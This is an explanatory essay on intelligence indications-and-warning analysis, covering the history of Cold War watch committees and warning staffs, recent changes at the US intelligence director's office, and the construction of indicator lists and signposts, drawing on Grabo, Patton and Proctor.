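# Indications and Warning Analysis: Indicator Lists, Signposts and Competing Hypotheses in Intelligence, and Their Use for Tracking AI

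## What is indications and warning analysis, and what do its terms mean?

Indications and warning, usually abbreviated I&W, is the branch of intelligence that tries to detect preparations for a harmful event, typically a military attack, and to alert the people who can do something about it. Analysts list in advance the steps the event would require, watch for evidence that someone is taking them, and assess that evidence as a whole. The United States developed the method after the Second World War, with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in mind. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) dates the first lists of such steps to about 1948. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning for the US government for three decades, wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. The US military's joint intelligence manual, *Joint Publication 2-0*, has since shortened the name to "warning", though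 the older phrase describes the method better.

Suppose State A has moved forty thousand troops to its border with State B. Satellite photographs show tanks, artillery and fuel trucks that were not there a month ago. State A's government calls this an exercise, and it does hold exercises in the region most autumns. It also has an old territorial claim against State B and has recently become more vocal about it. Analysts in State B have three explanations to choose between: State A may be about to invade, it may be bluffing to extract concessions without a fight, or it may be holding a routine exercise.

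Most of the visible evidence fits all three. An invading army needs tanks at the border, a bluff needs tanks that the other side can see, and an exercise needs tanks too. State A can also tamper with the evidence through denial or deception. Denial means hiding real activity from analysts. Deception means creating false evidence, or a false explanation for true evidence, so that they reach the wrong conclusion. According to Grabo, the usual cover story for a build-up has always been that the troops are on manoeuvres.

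### Indicators and indications

The method's two basic terms, "indicator" and "indication", mean different things. Thomas Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a once-secret CIA article about watching the Soviet Union, defines an indicator as "a major action which the Soviets must take before they are ready for hostilities". An indication is evidence that they are taking or have taken that action. In the border case, "State A sets up field hospitals near the front" is an indicator, and analysts can list it years before any crisis. A photograph of tents with red crosses on the roofs is an indication, and a lorry driver's rumour about deliveries of blood is a weaker one.

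Patton calls the distinction between indicators and indications essential and complains that everyone loses sight of it in ordinary speech. Confusing the two causes errors. An analyst who reports "six indicators" may mean six separate steps toward war or six reports of the same field hospital, all of which may trace back to one lorry driver. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), calls this false confirmation and treats it as a constant hazard in a crisis. The opposite mistake is to treat a missing indication as a missing indicator. If nobody has photographed a field hospital, there may be no hospital, or cloud may have hidden it. Grabo writes that even a major crisis may involve only a small part of a full indicator list, and that the best collection system will observe an even smaller part.

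Grabo's definition of an indicator is also looser than Patton's, since it includes any step that the adversary "should or may" take. The difference matters when a step does not occur. If State A must stock ammunition before it can fight, solid evidence that it has not done so counts heavily against an invasion. The absence of a reservist call-up proves little if that step was only possible. Later usage is similarly broad and covers any step or change, named in advance, that analysts expect to see if a given development is under way. Readers of an indicator list therefore need to know which entries are necessary and which are only likely.

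### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is warning that an attack or other major development is in preparation, given early enough for a government to change its policy. Tactical warning is warning that the attack is imminent or has begun. State B might get strategic warning six weeks ahead, which leaves time to call up reserves and ask allies for help. Tactical warning might come from a radar screen showing aircraft crossing the border, when the officer on duty can do little more than order people into shelters and guns to fire. Strategic warning also makes tactical warning more useful. Grabo points out that without strategic warning, nobody may have told the collectors to look harder, and commanders may ignore or misread the last-minute signal.

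People in the field have never agreed on where to draw the line between strategic and tactical warning. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a survey of the subject for the US National Intelligence University, reproduces the Pentagon's 2017 definitions. They put strategic warning months to years ahead, "operational" warning days to weeks ahead, and tactical warning hours ahead or less. Yet *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) also found recent usage in which days to weeks counts as tactical. Proctor would phase out both terms, partly because agencies can use fixed time limits to claim jurisdiction or avoid inconvenient work, and partly because a new technology may call for years of notice where a troop movement calls for months. The objection to fixed time limits is sound, but the distinction still holds if it is defined by what the recipient can still do.

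Strategic warning also does not require a date. Grabo describes it as a forecast that an attack is probable, not that it is imminent. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 and 21 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7 and 8 May, then waited there for more than three months. An analyst who gave warning in May would have been right about the preparations but would have seemed wrong until the invasion in August.

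### Capability and intention

Intelligence analysts conventionally treat a threat as capability plus intention. Capability is what State A's forces could do if ordered, which depends on things like how many brigades are at the border and whether they have fuel and ammunition there. Intention is what State A's leaders mean to do. Under an old military rule, analysts should estimate capability and leave intention alone. Grabo accepts the rule for a commander in the field, who would be foolish to leave a flank open because he thinks the enemy does not plan to attack it. She rejects it for national intelligence, because governments want to know what is going to happen and blame their intelligence services when nobody told them.

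Grabo's cases also suggest that capability is harder to judge than the rule implies. China's deployments to Manchuria before its November 1950 offensive in Korea were probably at least double what most estimates allowed. Intention, however, is sometimes plain from capability alone. In the spring of 1944, German generals could tell from the forces massing in Britain that the Allies were going to invade. Governments do not normally pay for huge, disruptive build-ups with no thought of using them, and Grabo says that an extraordinary build-up is often the most important single indication of intent. Patton reasons similarly. The article sorts indicators into four time stages, and the last stage includes actions so urgent and costly that they suggest a commitment to war.

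This inference only partly resolves the border case. It helps rule out an exercise, because few states mobilise their reserves and strip other fronts for training. It is much weaker at ruling out a bluff. A threat works only if the force looks able to carry it out, so a government that hopes to frighten its neighbour will make many of the same preparations as one that means to invade. Patton similarly concedes that in a local dispute, the build-up for a limited attack may be as complete as it will ever be when the leaders have not decided to attack. A spy could not then discover their intention, because they have not formed one.

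An intention can also be conditional. Grabo argues that a state that never attacks because its threats succeeded may still have been ready to attack. Her example is October 1962, when the United States did not strike the Soviet missile bases in Cuba because the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. Her logic is right, but anyone whose warning has not come true could use the same argument to defend it.

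### How warning differs from current reporting and from forecasting

Current intelligence is the daily account of what has just happened. Grabo argues that the people who write it are not the best placed to give warning. Evidence of preparation builds up over weeks and months, and an item that looked worthless in August may matter a good deal in October, if someone has kept it. Daily reporting can also mislead its readers shortly before an attack. Once an attacking state's troops are in place, there is little left to move, so new indications can stop appearing ten days or two weeks before the attack. Readers who see nothing new in the bulletin then think that the danger has eased.

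Warning differs more subtly from forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, ideally by a given date. Warning requires such estimates too, but also a judgment of how bad the event would be. In her 1987 monograph, Grabo suggests that even a 10 per cent estimate of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have been enough to get the US fleet dispersed. A forecaster would have concluded from that figure that an attack was unlikely, but a warning officer should still have raised the alarm at once because the attack would have been so damaging.

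Proctor finds this attitude throughout the literature, under the slogan "possibilities over probabilities." Patton wanted warning analysts to assume, at least provisionally, that every military exercise was a deployment or a rehearsal for attack. Taken literally, that would mean an alarm on State B's border every autumn. Someone still has to judge how likely an attack is. Grabo calls it totally erroneous to think that warning means assuming the worst case, because a service that did so would soon lose all credibility.

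Grabo's best-known principle is that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. On this view, an analyst in State B who is certain of an invasion but tells no one has not produced a warning. Neither has an analyst who writes on page four that State A could attack if its leaders chose to. Grabo singles out that kind of sentence because it can reassure a busy reader that State A has not yet decided to attack.

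She goes further and says that the effort has failed if no action follows where action was needed. Proctor's standard is less demanding. He counts a warning as successful if it brings the decision-maker to a distinct point of decision, even if the decision is to do nothing. This standard seems fairer, since analysts do not control what leaders do. It also distinguishes analysts' failures from surprise despite warning, which is mostly a failure of leaders, who were warned but still unprepared. One possible remedy is a trigger, a response that leaders agree in advance to make when a stated indicator or level appears.

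### Signposts, structured techniques and the weight of evidence

Analysts build an indicator list by working backwards from one feared event to the steps that must or may come before it. A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that would show which of several possible futures is arriving. In the border case, State B's analysts might decide that units returning to barracks on the announced date would point to an exercise, and that a public ultimatum with a deadline would point to coercion. Many writers use "indicator" and "signpost" interchangeably, which does little harm as long as the analyst asks what each event would look like under the other explanations.

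Both are structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step written procedures that aim to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* justifies them on the grounds that information is incomplete and ambiguous, foreign actors' intentions and capabilities are hard to understand, and the human mind has inherent limits. The basic techniques formed the core of foundation courses at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, according to DIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008). One of the best-known techniques is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which scores each item of evidence against several explanations and favours the one with the least evidence against it. When the research organisation RAND looked into whether the techniques improve analysis, US intelligence agencies were promoting them strongly but had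 made little effort to find out.

Two ideas from probability underlie all of these methods. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how likely it was before the new evidence arrived. If State A has massed troops in the same place every autumn for years and always sent them home, the prior probability of invasion this autumn is low. The likelihood ratio is how probable the new evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, divided by how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. It determines how far the analyst should move from the prior. Tanks near the border are about as probable in an exercise as in an invasion, so they should barely change the analyst's estimate. Fresh blood spoils and is hardly needed in an exercise, so stocks of it are far more probable before a real attack. Analysts use the term diagnosticity for how well evidence separates one hypothesis from another.

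Tanks at the border do not make an invasion certain, even though an invasion would certainly involve them. Evidence that separates two explanations may also not help in judging a third. The stocks of blood make an exercise less likely, but a determined bluffer could stock blood too and make sure that the neighbours heard about it. Grabo adds that analysts who begin with different priors tend to reach different conclusions even when they read the later evidence in much the same way, so a disagreement that appears to be about this week's photographs may come from what each analyst believed last year.

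### What kinds of event the method was designed for

Official descriptions of I&W give it a broad scope. DVIDS's *DIA Five-Year Plan Updates Strategic Warning Mission*, a US military news item, lists insurgencies and terrorist attacks alongside imminent hostilities. Grabo's scope is narrower, closer to the traditional sense of warning, which chiefly concerned the threat of military action by a foreign power. By 1987 policymakers also expected some warning of oil crises, drug trafficking and terrorism, but she set most of these aside as specialised subjects, with terrorism possibly the hardest of all.

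The method suits that case because an army has to prepare before it can attack. Someone has to make a decision and pass it down through a large organisation. The organisation then has to do expensive things in roughly the right order over days or months, many of them outdoors where they can be seen. I&W was designed to detect deliberate, expensive preparations by an organised adversary, and it works less well as those features weaken. Patton was already worried about missiles, which shorten the time between decision and attack and leave less to see beforehand, and admitted that the missile field still had no satisfactory indicator list. Proctor cites the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal's view that the question of capabilities has basically disappeared for cyberattacks, because there is no build-up to count.

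Some harmful events have no adversary behind them. Proctor describes a school of analysts who argue that complex systems can produce dangerous behaviour that nobody intended. Some political events also develop too quickly for the method. Grabo gives the example of the Hungarian revolt of 1956, which broke out so suddenly that warning analysis and current reporting became nearly the same job.

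## How did governments organise warning during the Cold War, and what became of it?

Evidence that a country is preparing to attack seldom arrives in one place. In 1948 the US armed services, the State Department and the new CIA each held part of what the United States knew about Soviet forces, and nobody had decided who should combine it. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* (Sayle, 2025) retells a possibly apocryphal story in which President Truman, receiving conflicting reports during the Berlin blockade, asked who was keeping track of these indications.

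British analysts had already given the Americans a check list for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany. The Americans lengthened it to 112 indicators and sent it back, and the British cut it to 81. The American agencies took longer to agree on who should watch for the indicators. Early in 1949 State Department officials suggested continuing an ad hoc committee as a Watch Committee, but the CIA resisted because it considered the job its own. Late that year the agencies settled for a Check List Group. Each agency named two officers to follow the evidence on the list, and they were supposed to form an informal network and meet regularly.

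By January 1950 the army had decided this was not enough, and the agencies began drafting procedures for a proper Watch Committee. They were still negotiating its charter when North Korean tanks crossed the 38th parallel in June. That autumn they merged the committee with one the army ran. The new Watch Committee had to report every week on signs of hostile Soviet or Communist intentions, and to alert the government if war was coming.

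US warning analysts had poor information in the early 1950s. A 1953 report to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy, offered no guarantee of adequate warning before someone detected hostile formations. Huntington Sheldon of the CIA led a long review, which produced the National Indications Center in 1954. CIA officials soon pointed out that analysts also needed to know what US forces were doing. If those forces did something provocative and the Soviet Union reacted, an analyst who knew only about the reaction might mistake it for preparation to attack. The council agreed to share information about US operations, with the president settling any disputes.

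Sheldon's group had visited the Air Force's warning centre at Colorado Springs, where staff plugged each new indication into a wall-mounted board. As plugs accumulated against an indicator, its colour changed from yellow to red to black. G. G. Crean, who chaired Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, also visited and noticed that every plug counted the same and that the system discouraged anyone from re-evaluating old ones. He thought the whole board might turn black without a war following. Sheldon did not think the board was a satisfactory method either.

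### One week of the Watch Committee

Patton describes a national system that relied on face-to-face debate among the members of a committee. They were intelligence officers of general or senior colonel rank from the major agencies, and the deputy director of central intelligence chaired the meetings. The National Indications Center, which worked for the committee, had a staff of 25, made up of colonels and navy captains on loan from the agencies and a support team for administration, communications and graphics. An intelligence officer was on duty there around the clock.

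The cycle began on Friday. Until noon on Monday, the centre and the agencies screened incoming reports for anything that might bear on an attack. On Monday afternoon, the centre's staff wrote a preliminary agenda and sent it out by teletype. On Tuesday, each agency held a "pre-watch" meeting, with someone from the centre present, and chose the material it would bring.

The committee met on Wednesday morning. Its members went through the evidence aloud and on charts for two or three hours, then wrote their conclusions at the table. In the afternoon they cleared the wording with their chiefs, who sat on the US Intelligence Board, and the centre sent the agreed conclusions to officials. It also drafted a longer report summarising the evidence. On Thursday board members and desk analysts corrected the draft, and the staff revised it. The printed report went out on Friday morning, when the next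 week's screening began.

Patton admits that the procedure was sometimes ponderous, but he defends it as practice, because people who settled minor issues together every week could agree quickly when an urgent one came up. On occasion a conclusion reached the White House less than an hour after the committee's members had been called in, though Patton does not say what those conclusions were or whether they were right. Speed mattered more each year as the expected warning time shrank. In 1954 US intelligence estimated that the system could give between 30 days' and six months' warning of a full-scale Soviet attack, provided the Soviet Union mobilised first. By 1957 it thought there might be a few hours' notice, or none beyond what radar could provide.

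J. Patrick Coyne, who worked for the president's board of intelligence advisers, was less impressed. The U.S. Army briefing paper *The Watch Committee* (1962) lists his complaints that the centre had never had enough staff, had no direct link to the military's indications centres around the world, and received some information late, unofficially or not at all. He also wanted the committee's reports to show significant differences of opinion, citing the building of the Berlin Wall and a coup in Syria. He suggested looking into whether the Pentagon's DIA could take over the work.

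The officials who reviewed Coyne's complaints concluded that the centre was properly organised and effective. They recommended six more people, faster communications and a pneumatic tube to the Pentagon's message centres. The army's summary of their conclusions contains nothing about the hidden disagreements, although the full reply was supposed to cover all of his points.

### Britain and Canada

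Britain made warning part of the much wider job of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). The committee, which grew out of a 1936 decision, brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior civil servants from the departments that make policy. From 1950 it produced the Perimeter Review, a weekly survey of the countries around the Soviet bloc. The review's first purpose was to spot Soviet preparations for war.

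Members had to agree on every report. A joint committee restrains excitable members, but it can also keep a correct minority view out of the report. The historian Michael Goodman, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The Joint Intelligence Committee*, thinks the need for agreement often produced the blandest wording that everyone could accept. He judges that most of the committee's strategic assessments from the Cold War were so equivocal that they would have fitted many different outcomes. Coyne had complained of something similar in Washington.

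In 1980 Douglas Nicoll, a British intelligence veteran, began reviewing seven cases of foreign aggression. He concluded that warning of a Soviet attack on the West had to be the highest priority of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). The committee discussed his report on 4 March 1982 and said it was alert to the lessons. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands the following month. After an official inquiry criticised the JIC for failing to warn of Argentina's intentions, Britain created a senior post on its assessments staff focused on early warning. According to Goodman, the holder of that post was instrumental in spotting, in 1983, that Soviet leaders had over-reacted to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

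Canada collected little intelligence of its own. Its Joint Intelligence Committee turned down an indications system in 1950 but approved one in December 1953, after officers had visited the US Air Force. Under the plan, every research officer received a master list of indicators. An officer who came across a relevant item would write it on an index card and send it in marked urgent, with a copy for Washington. Military intelligence objected that a country with so few sources would only duplicate American work.

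Ivor Bowen, another member of the Canadian committee, answered that in a real crisis the Americans might be too busy to remember Canada, so the habit of exchanging information had to exist beforehand. Crean also worried that, because the two countries had linked their air defences, commanders in Colorado Springs might call an alert before anyone in Ottawa had seen the intelligence behind it. Sayle traces a later agreement on alerts between Canada, Britain and the United States to a letter that Crean wrote to London in 1954.

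### The warning staff and the warning officer

The United States replaced the National Indications Center with a smaller Strategic Warning Staff in 1974, according to the CIA's *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff* (1981), though other sources say 1975. The staff worked in the Pentagon under a CIA officer and concentrated on the Soviet Union, China and North Korea. In October 1978 the CIA's director added a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, so that one person would be accountable for all warning work.

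The warning officer had considerable authority on paper. He was to look for competing interpretations among the agencies, recommend warnings to the director and, when time was short, warn the president directly. The other National Intelligence Officers, most of whom covered a region, were responsible for warning in their own fields and had to hold reviews at least monthly. In this mixed system, regional experts did most of the analysis and a specialist checked that they had not missed or softened anything.

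According to the 1981 paper, a draft by the warning officer's assistant, officials had gradually realised that most warning failures had nothing to do with an attack on American forces. Some colleagues thought the Strategic Warning Staff's analysts were "sitting around waiting for World War III". The main document for issuing national warnings was the Alert Memorandum, and 24 of the 31 issued since 1978 concerned places that the staff did not cover.

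Meanwhile, the warning officer had two people of his own to follow the rest of the world. In 1979 the director had approved moving three positions to his office, but the transfer never happened. The two offices were miles apart and communicated by secure telephone and shuttle bus. The assistant recommended abolishing the staff and giving the warning officer six professionals at CIA headquarters. He had an obvious interest in this recommendation, but the count of memoranda supports it.

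### A few specialists, or every analyst?

These reorganisations arose from a dispute about who should do the work. One side wants a small group that reads everything as possible preparation for an attack, while the other wants every analyst to be responsible for warning in their own subject.

Patton favoured the small group. He thought that trying to instil the right attitude in the entire workforce would be like a highway safety campaign or "a campaign against sin", and that if it succeeded, it might make everyone alarmist. A few specialists could maintain the attitude and rely on others for expertise. They could also pester colleagues about fragments of information that nobody else thought important.

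Davis's *A Watchman for All Seasons*, a CIA article from the late 1960s, illustrates what a warning analyst adds. An imaginary power called Great Frusina threatens a small neighbour that has a defence pact with the United States. The political analyst sees an attempt to distract a discontented public. The economic analyst works out how long the logistics would take, and the military analyst counts units near the border. The warning analyst asks whether the quarrel might be cover for a surprise attack on the United States, and checks whether Frusinian submarines have left their usual waters or museums have begun crating their art. Other analysts are supposed to consider such possibilities too, but doing so is the warning analyst's "sole obligation".

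Proctor makes the strongest case that ordinary intelligence offices will not do warning work. Customers constantly ask for current intelligence, so offices produce it. Managers may reward the number of publications, which has the same effect. An office also needs a settled view of its subject, and the people who formed that view are badly placed to challenge it. Proctor thinks individual analysts can learn to think about warning, but doubts that ordinary offices will give them the chance. It is also hard to hold anyone accountable for a failure if everyone is responsible for warning.

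*Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* (Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, 2018) reports the objection that a small central warning office comes to depend on the personality of whoever runs it, while country experts carry on without it. The history of the Strategic Warning Staff partly supports this argument for dispersing warning work, but the staff's problem was a mandate limited to three adversaries, which a director could have widened without abolishing the specialists.

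Specialists also defend their position by arguing, less convincingly, that only a rare kind of person is good at warning. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, two former intelligence analysts who wrote a history of the subject, take this view, as Grabo did. Proctor replies that none of them has shown how the qualities they want differ from those of any good analyst. That seems right, and the case for a dedicated group does not depend on their claim.

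Warning specialists have also been accused of crying wolf. Davis says that a warning analyst should sound more ominous than other analysts, but also that repeated warnings about North Korea had dulled people's reactions before June 1950. Patton thought the Watch Committee solved this problem because specialists had to convince colleagues from other agencies before a warning went out. In his experience, the system reduced false scares, many of which started outside intelligence. But he gives no figures, and Coyne's complaint suggests that requiring this agreement could also remove justified dissent.

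The 31 Alert Memoranda amount to a little more than one a month, which does not seem like constant alarm. This is only a rough check, because the CIA paper does not record how many of the warnings came true, and regional officers led the work on many of the memoranda. Nobody in this dispute has compared the false alarms and missed events of a dedicated office with those of a dispersed system.

Gentry and Gordon prefer a hybrid, according to *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, a review of their 2019 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Proctor warns that hybrids produce turf fights and need more authority and access to leaders than they usually get. The warning officer of 1981, who had two assistants and used a shuttle bus, is a fair example of that shortfall. Even so, a hybrid looks like the best available option, because regional experts know what is normal in their countries and someone else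 has to keep asking unwelcome questions.

### The end of the warning officer

The United States, by contrast, ended the warning officer's post in 2011, and officials described warning as the mission of all analysts. Weinbaum and colleagues give that date, as does Kimmelman's *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence* (2017), which cites Gentry. Kimmelman adds that the director of national intelligence made the decision. Congress created the director's office (ODNI) in 2004 to coordinate the US intelligence agencies after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons.

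It is less certain why the post was abolished than when. Kimmelman links the decision to policymakers coming to prefer, after the Cold War, tactical warning with details of what would happen and when. Money may also have played a part. FAS's *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized* reported that James Clapper, the director at the time, was shrinking ODNI and cutting functions that neither law nor executive order required. Abolishing the post would fit those cuts, since its duties came from an internal directive, but no public order or statement from Clapper appears to confirm the connection.

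Warning had little prominence after it became everyone's job. Weinbaum and colleagues found a single mention of it in the 2014 National Intelligence Strategy, in a line about anticipating new issues. By 2018 the National Intelligence Council, the group of senior analysts to which the warning officer had belonged, was testing whether some of its officers needed a special warning adviser. Weinbaum and colleagues thought this looked like a partial return to the old arrangement. The Pentagon kept its own warning network and issued a new directive for it in 2020.

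### ODNI and the council since 2025

ODNI has since become much smaller. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced a restructuring that would cut its staff by more than 40 per cent. By July 2026 about 1,300 people remained, according to *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (2026), by Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, and Michael Feinberg, a former FBI official. The article fiercely attacks the office's recent leadership, so its predictions deserve more caution than its account of who has left.

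The National Intelligence Council had already come into conflict with the administration before the restructuring. In April 2025 it assessed that Venezuela's government had not directed a criminal gang's entry into the United States, which undercut the administration's position in court. Gabbard's chief of staff pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the assessment. The acting chair refused, and Gabbard removed him in May.

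Gabbard resigned in 2026, and President Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in intelligence, the acting director. Pulte fired the official who oversaw the council and dismissed at least 21 of its career staff, which Curlee and Feinberg say all but liquidated it. Pulte also had staff list roughly 300 people for possible dismissal at the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together the government's intelligence on terrorism. After Pulte's appointment, Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the council, defended its neutrality. *Estimating the estimators*, an intelligence-history newsletter, quotes him as writing, "I had no idea of the politics of my people".

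These dismissals matter more for warning than they would have before 2011. The council's regional officers used to share the job of warning with a specialist who could go directly to the president. The dispersed system has no such specialist, and the acting chair's removal may discourage analysts from reporting bad news. Trump had nominated the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton as permanent director but cancelled his confirmation hearing hours before it was due. In early July Pulte was still in charge, and Curlee and Feinberg expected further rounds of firings.

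## How is an indicator list built and kept up to date?

Warning analysts use an indicator list, which they write by working backwards from the event they fear. Grabo thought that compiling a list might be more useful than having one, because it makes analysts study in detail how their adversary would go to war. It also brings together warning analysts, who know the theory but often not the specifics, and researchers who have read the adversary's mobilisation laws.

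### From the feared event to something visible

Analysts begin by stating the event precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it happened. They would write "State A's army crosses the border and seizes territory within the next six months" rather than "State A becomes more aggressive." The wording also determines which indicators belong on the list, since a full invasion needs thousands of lorries and a night raid on a border post may need none.

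Next they work out what preparations an attacker would make. Grabo names three sources of knowledge. The first is logic and long precedent, which show that any attacker must supply its troops, move or at least alert them, and give the order. The second is the adversary's doctrine and rules. If the law lets the army hold reservists for only three months in peacetime, a fourth month may mean that the government has passed a secret wartime decree. The third is what the same state did in its last real crisis. Grabo preferred crises that had ended in fighting, because otherwise nobody can be sure which measures were preparations for war. US analysts refined their lists for the Soviet Union and its allies after watching them prepare to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968.

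Analysts then have to restate each step as something a person or a camera could report. "Mobilisation of manpower" is too broad, and Grabo says a list may break it into a dozen or more separate actions. Vague adjectives are also a problem, and the training slides in Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012) identify "nervous" and "abnormal" as words that need a tangible definition before anyone can use them reliably. In the border case, "State A calls up an unusual number of reservists" might become "reservists from at least two provinces are still in uniform after three months".

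Every indicator also needs a source that could detect the action it describes. Some will have none, but Grabo would keep them on the list because a collector may learn of the action by chance. It seems wise to mark these indicators as having no source, or readers will take the lack of reports as a sign that the action isn't happening.

The full list is not much use to collectors in the field. Grabo describes it as one more document for them to keep in the safe. When something ominous begins, collectors need to know exactly what to look for in their own area and to be excused from routine requests while they look. Patton suggested writing some reporting orders in advance that would take effect only in a crisis, when facts that nobody had wanted before would start to matter.

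Once the indicators are in rough time order, someone has to decide who will judge whether each has occurred. That choice can matter more than how the indicators are worded. Grabo's example is the order of battle, the official record of which enemy units exist and where they are. The specialists who kept it wanted firm proof before they "accepted" a new unit, and delays of two or three years were not unusual. In 1964 and 1965 they would accept only a very small increase in North Vietnam's forces. Warning analysts, relying largely on Hanoi's public appeals for recruits, argued that the forces could well have doubled, and a year later the agencies agreed with them. The strict standard worked well enough in peacetime, and Grabo did not want to abolish it, but in a crisis she wanted supervisors to hear both sides and deny the specialists a veto.

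### Patton's four stages and four kinds of list

Patton wanted a list to show which steps a government would take only after deciding on war, or at least most probably after it. He therefore sorted indicators into four stages:

- **Long range:** the state intensifies its work on particular military capabilities, because it either plans a general war or expects one.
- **Medium range:** it readies the country or its forces for any eventuality, or it has decided on war but has not yet issued specific plans and orders.
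- **Short range:** it alerts or positions forces for a specific attack, or to meet an attack that it expects from the other side.
- **Immediate range:** it takes steps that accompany the attack or come just before it. Patton admitted that analysts often merged this stage with the short-range one.

The agencies later gave up most of this, and by the time Grabo wrote her textbook, most lists no longer separated long-term from short-term preparations. She thought guessing the timing in advance could be dangerous. A programme to build submarines may begin so many years before a war that it doesn't help analysts judge whether one is coming. A supposedly last-minute step can come months early. One Soviet regiment reportedly drew its ammunition on 9 May 1968, more than three months before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. By contrast, the Soviet Union made all its preparations to crush the Hungarian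 revolt of 1956 within a few days. Reports also arrive late, so an action that looks new may have been going on for weeks.

These are good reasons not to read the stages as a countdown. They matter less for Patton's other purpose, which was to separate steps that keep a government's options open from steps that commit it. A stage column is still useful if readers treat it as a rough scale of commitment.

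Patton also planned four kinds of list, including general and functional lists. A general list would state the major expected actions in broad terms. Functional lists would go into far more detail on single subjects, such as ground forces, diplomacy, civil defence, military medicine and the weather service.

Each list in a third set would cover what one source might notice. One list covered changes in how the Soviet Union ran its broadcasts. Another was for embassy staff in Moscow, who might see during their daily business that some underground stations had closed and that fire engines were missing from their usual stations. Together these signs could support a suspicion that late-stage civil defence preparations had begun. Patton wanted a similar list for rail travellers, limited to what they could see from the train window.

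The last kind, the target list, would name particular units and installations. Only certain activity would matter at some of them, but any activity would matter at others, such as an air transport unit whose only purpose, analysts suspected, was to deliver nuclear weapons to operational commands.

The lists by source seem the best of the four ideas. An embassy driver who cannot look for "civil defence preparations" can easily notice an empty fire station. Patton expected the complete set to be massive, so he also planned a one-sheet version of each list.

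### Why so much of the list concerns supplies

According to Grabo, indicator lists usually have at least as many entries on supplies and transport as on any other subject. In 1968 the Soviet army took lorries and their drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest. For analysts who already expected an invasion of Czechoslovakia, the supply build-up was perhaps the most decisive evidence. An analyst could just about explain the army divisions around the border as pressure on the Czechoslovak government, but Grabo could think of no use for the supplies except an invasion.

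Supply preparations also disrupt ordinary life, which makes them easier to see. Grabo lists shortages of meat, fuel, transport and medicines as common signs that an army is taking what it needs, especially when several appear together. She thought analysts especially neglected medical preparations. Heavy purchases of anti-malarial drugs, for example, may reveal where troops are going. If a state stacks spare rails and emergency bridges beside its railways, it probably expects the lines to be bombed.

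Supply movements can also help analysts estimate when an attack will come. In 1945 Japanese intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have to devote the Trans-Siberian Railway to military traffic for at least 100 days before it could attack Manchuria. By late July the trains were carrying almost nothing but supplies and support troops. The Japanese concluded that the combat units were in place and that an attack could come at any time after 1 August, and the Soviet Union attacked on 8 August.

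American analysts did worse in 1968. They judged Soviet forces ready to invade Czechoslovakia on about 1 August, and concern eased when the first days of the month passed quietly. But supplies were still moving, and the Soviet Union did not announce the end of its supposed supply exercise until 10 August, ten days before the invasion began. Analysts therefore should not treat a pause in troop movements as evidence against an attack while stockpiles are still growing.

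Some entries appear to contradict each other. Many lists include both exceptionally heavy training and a near halt in training as signs of war. Grabo explains that an army may rehearse intensively weeks, months or even years before it attacks, but in a real alert it stops routine training and calls units back to their bases. An analyst who reports that "things look pretty quiet" may be describing that halt. A useful list would include a note on when each of the two entries applies.

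### The trouble with political indicators

Political entries are fewer and vaguer than military ones. Grabo quotes "protracted high-level leadership meetings" as a typical example, and notes that the leaders might be meeting about riots at home. Analysts can look up how many tanks a division should have, but they have no similar reference for how a government behaves before a war.

Sometimes the evidence is little more than a feeling. A few weeks before the Berlin blockade of 1948, General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, cabled Washington about "a subtle change in Soviet attitude which I cannot define". He feared that war might come suddenly, but admitted that he had no data to support the feeling. Grabo says such feelings have often been generally accurate. She may be right, but she doesn't count how many were followed by a crisis and how many weren't, and people remember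 the first kind and forget the second.

She still refused to treat politics as secondary. Frank Denny, who directed the National Indications Center in the early 1960s, argued that whether analysts see anything as preparation for an attack depends on a political judgment. If they think an attack is inconceivable, they will interpret troop movements as something else. American analysts split in this way over Czechoslovakia in mid-July 1968. Some thought an invasion would be irrational, so they were inclined to see the later deployments as more pressure. Others believed the Soviet Union would never accept losing control of the country and took the same deployments as preparations to invade.

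Adding another indicator to the list would not have settled that dispute, but analysts can state a list's political assumption at the top, where a reviewer can challenge it. They can also choose political indicators that name an act, such as a leader suddenly cancelling a planned trip. The meaning of the cancellation is still ambiguous, but everyone can agree that it happened.

### Signposts for several possible futures

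If a list covers only one event, such as an invasion, people using it will tend to find signs of that event. To counter this, the signposts-of-change technique in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* starts from several scenarios and uses a separate list for each. State B would have one list for an invasion, one for a bluff and one for an exercise.

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, and Randolph Pherson also taught the technique in their 2010 handbook of structured methods. In Pherson Associates' version, a group brainstorms what it would expect to see under each scenario, covering politics, economics and technology as well as military matters, and borrows ideas from similar past cases. The group then removes duplicates and looks for gaps.

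The slides name five qualities of a good indicator:

- It is **observable**, so that someone can realistically collect the evidence.
- It is **valid**, so that it really does bear on the scenario.
- It is **reliable**, so that different observers would report the same thing.
- It is **stable**, so that analysts can compare one month with the next.
- It is **unique**, so that it points to one scenario and not to its rivals.

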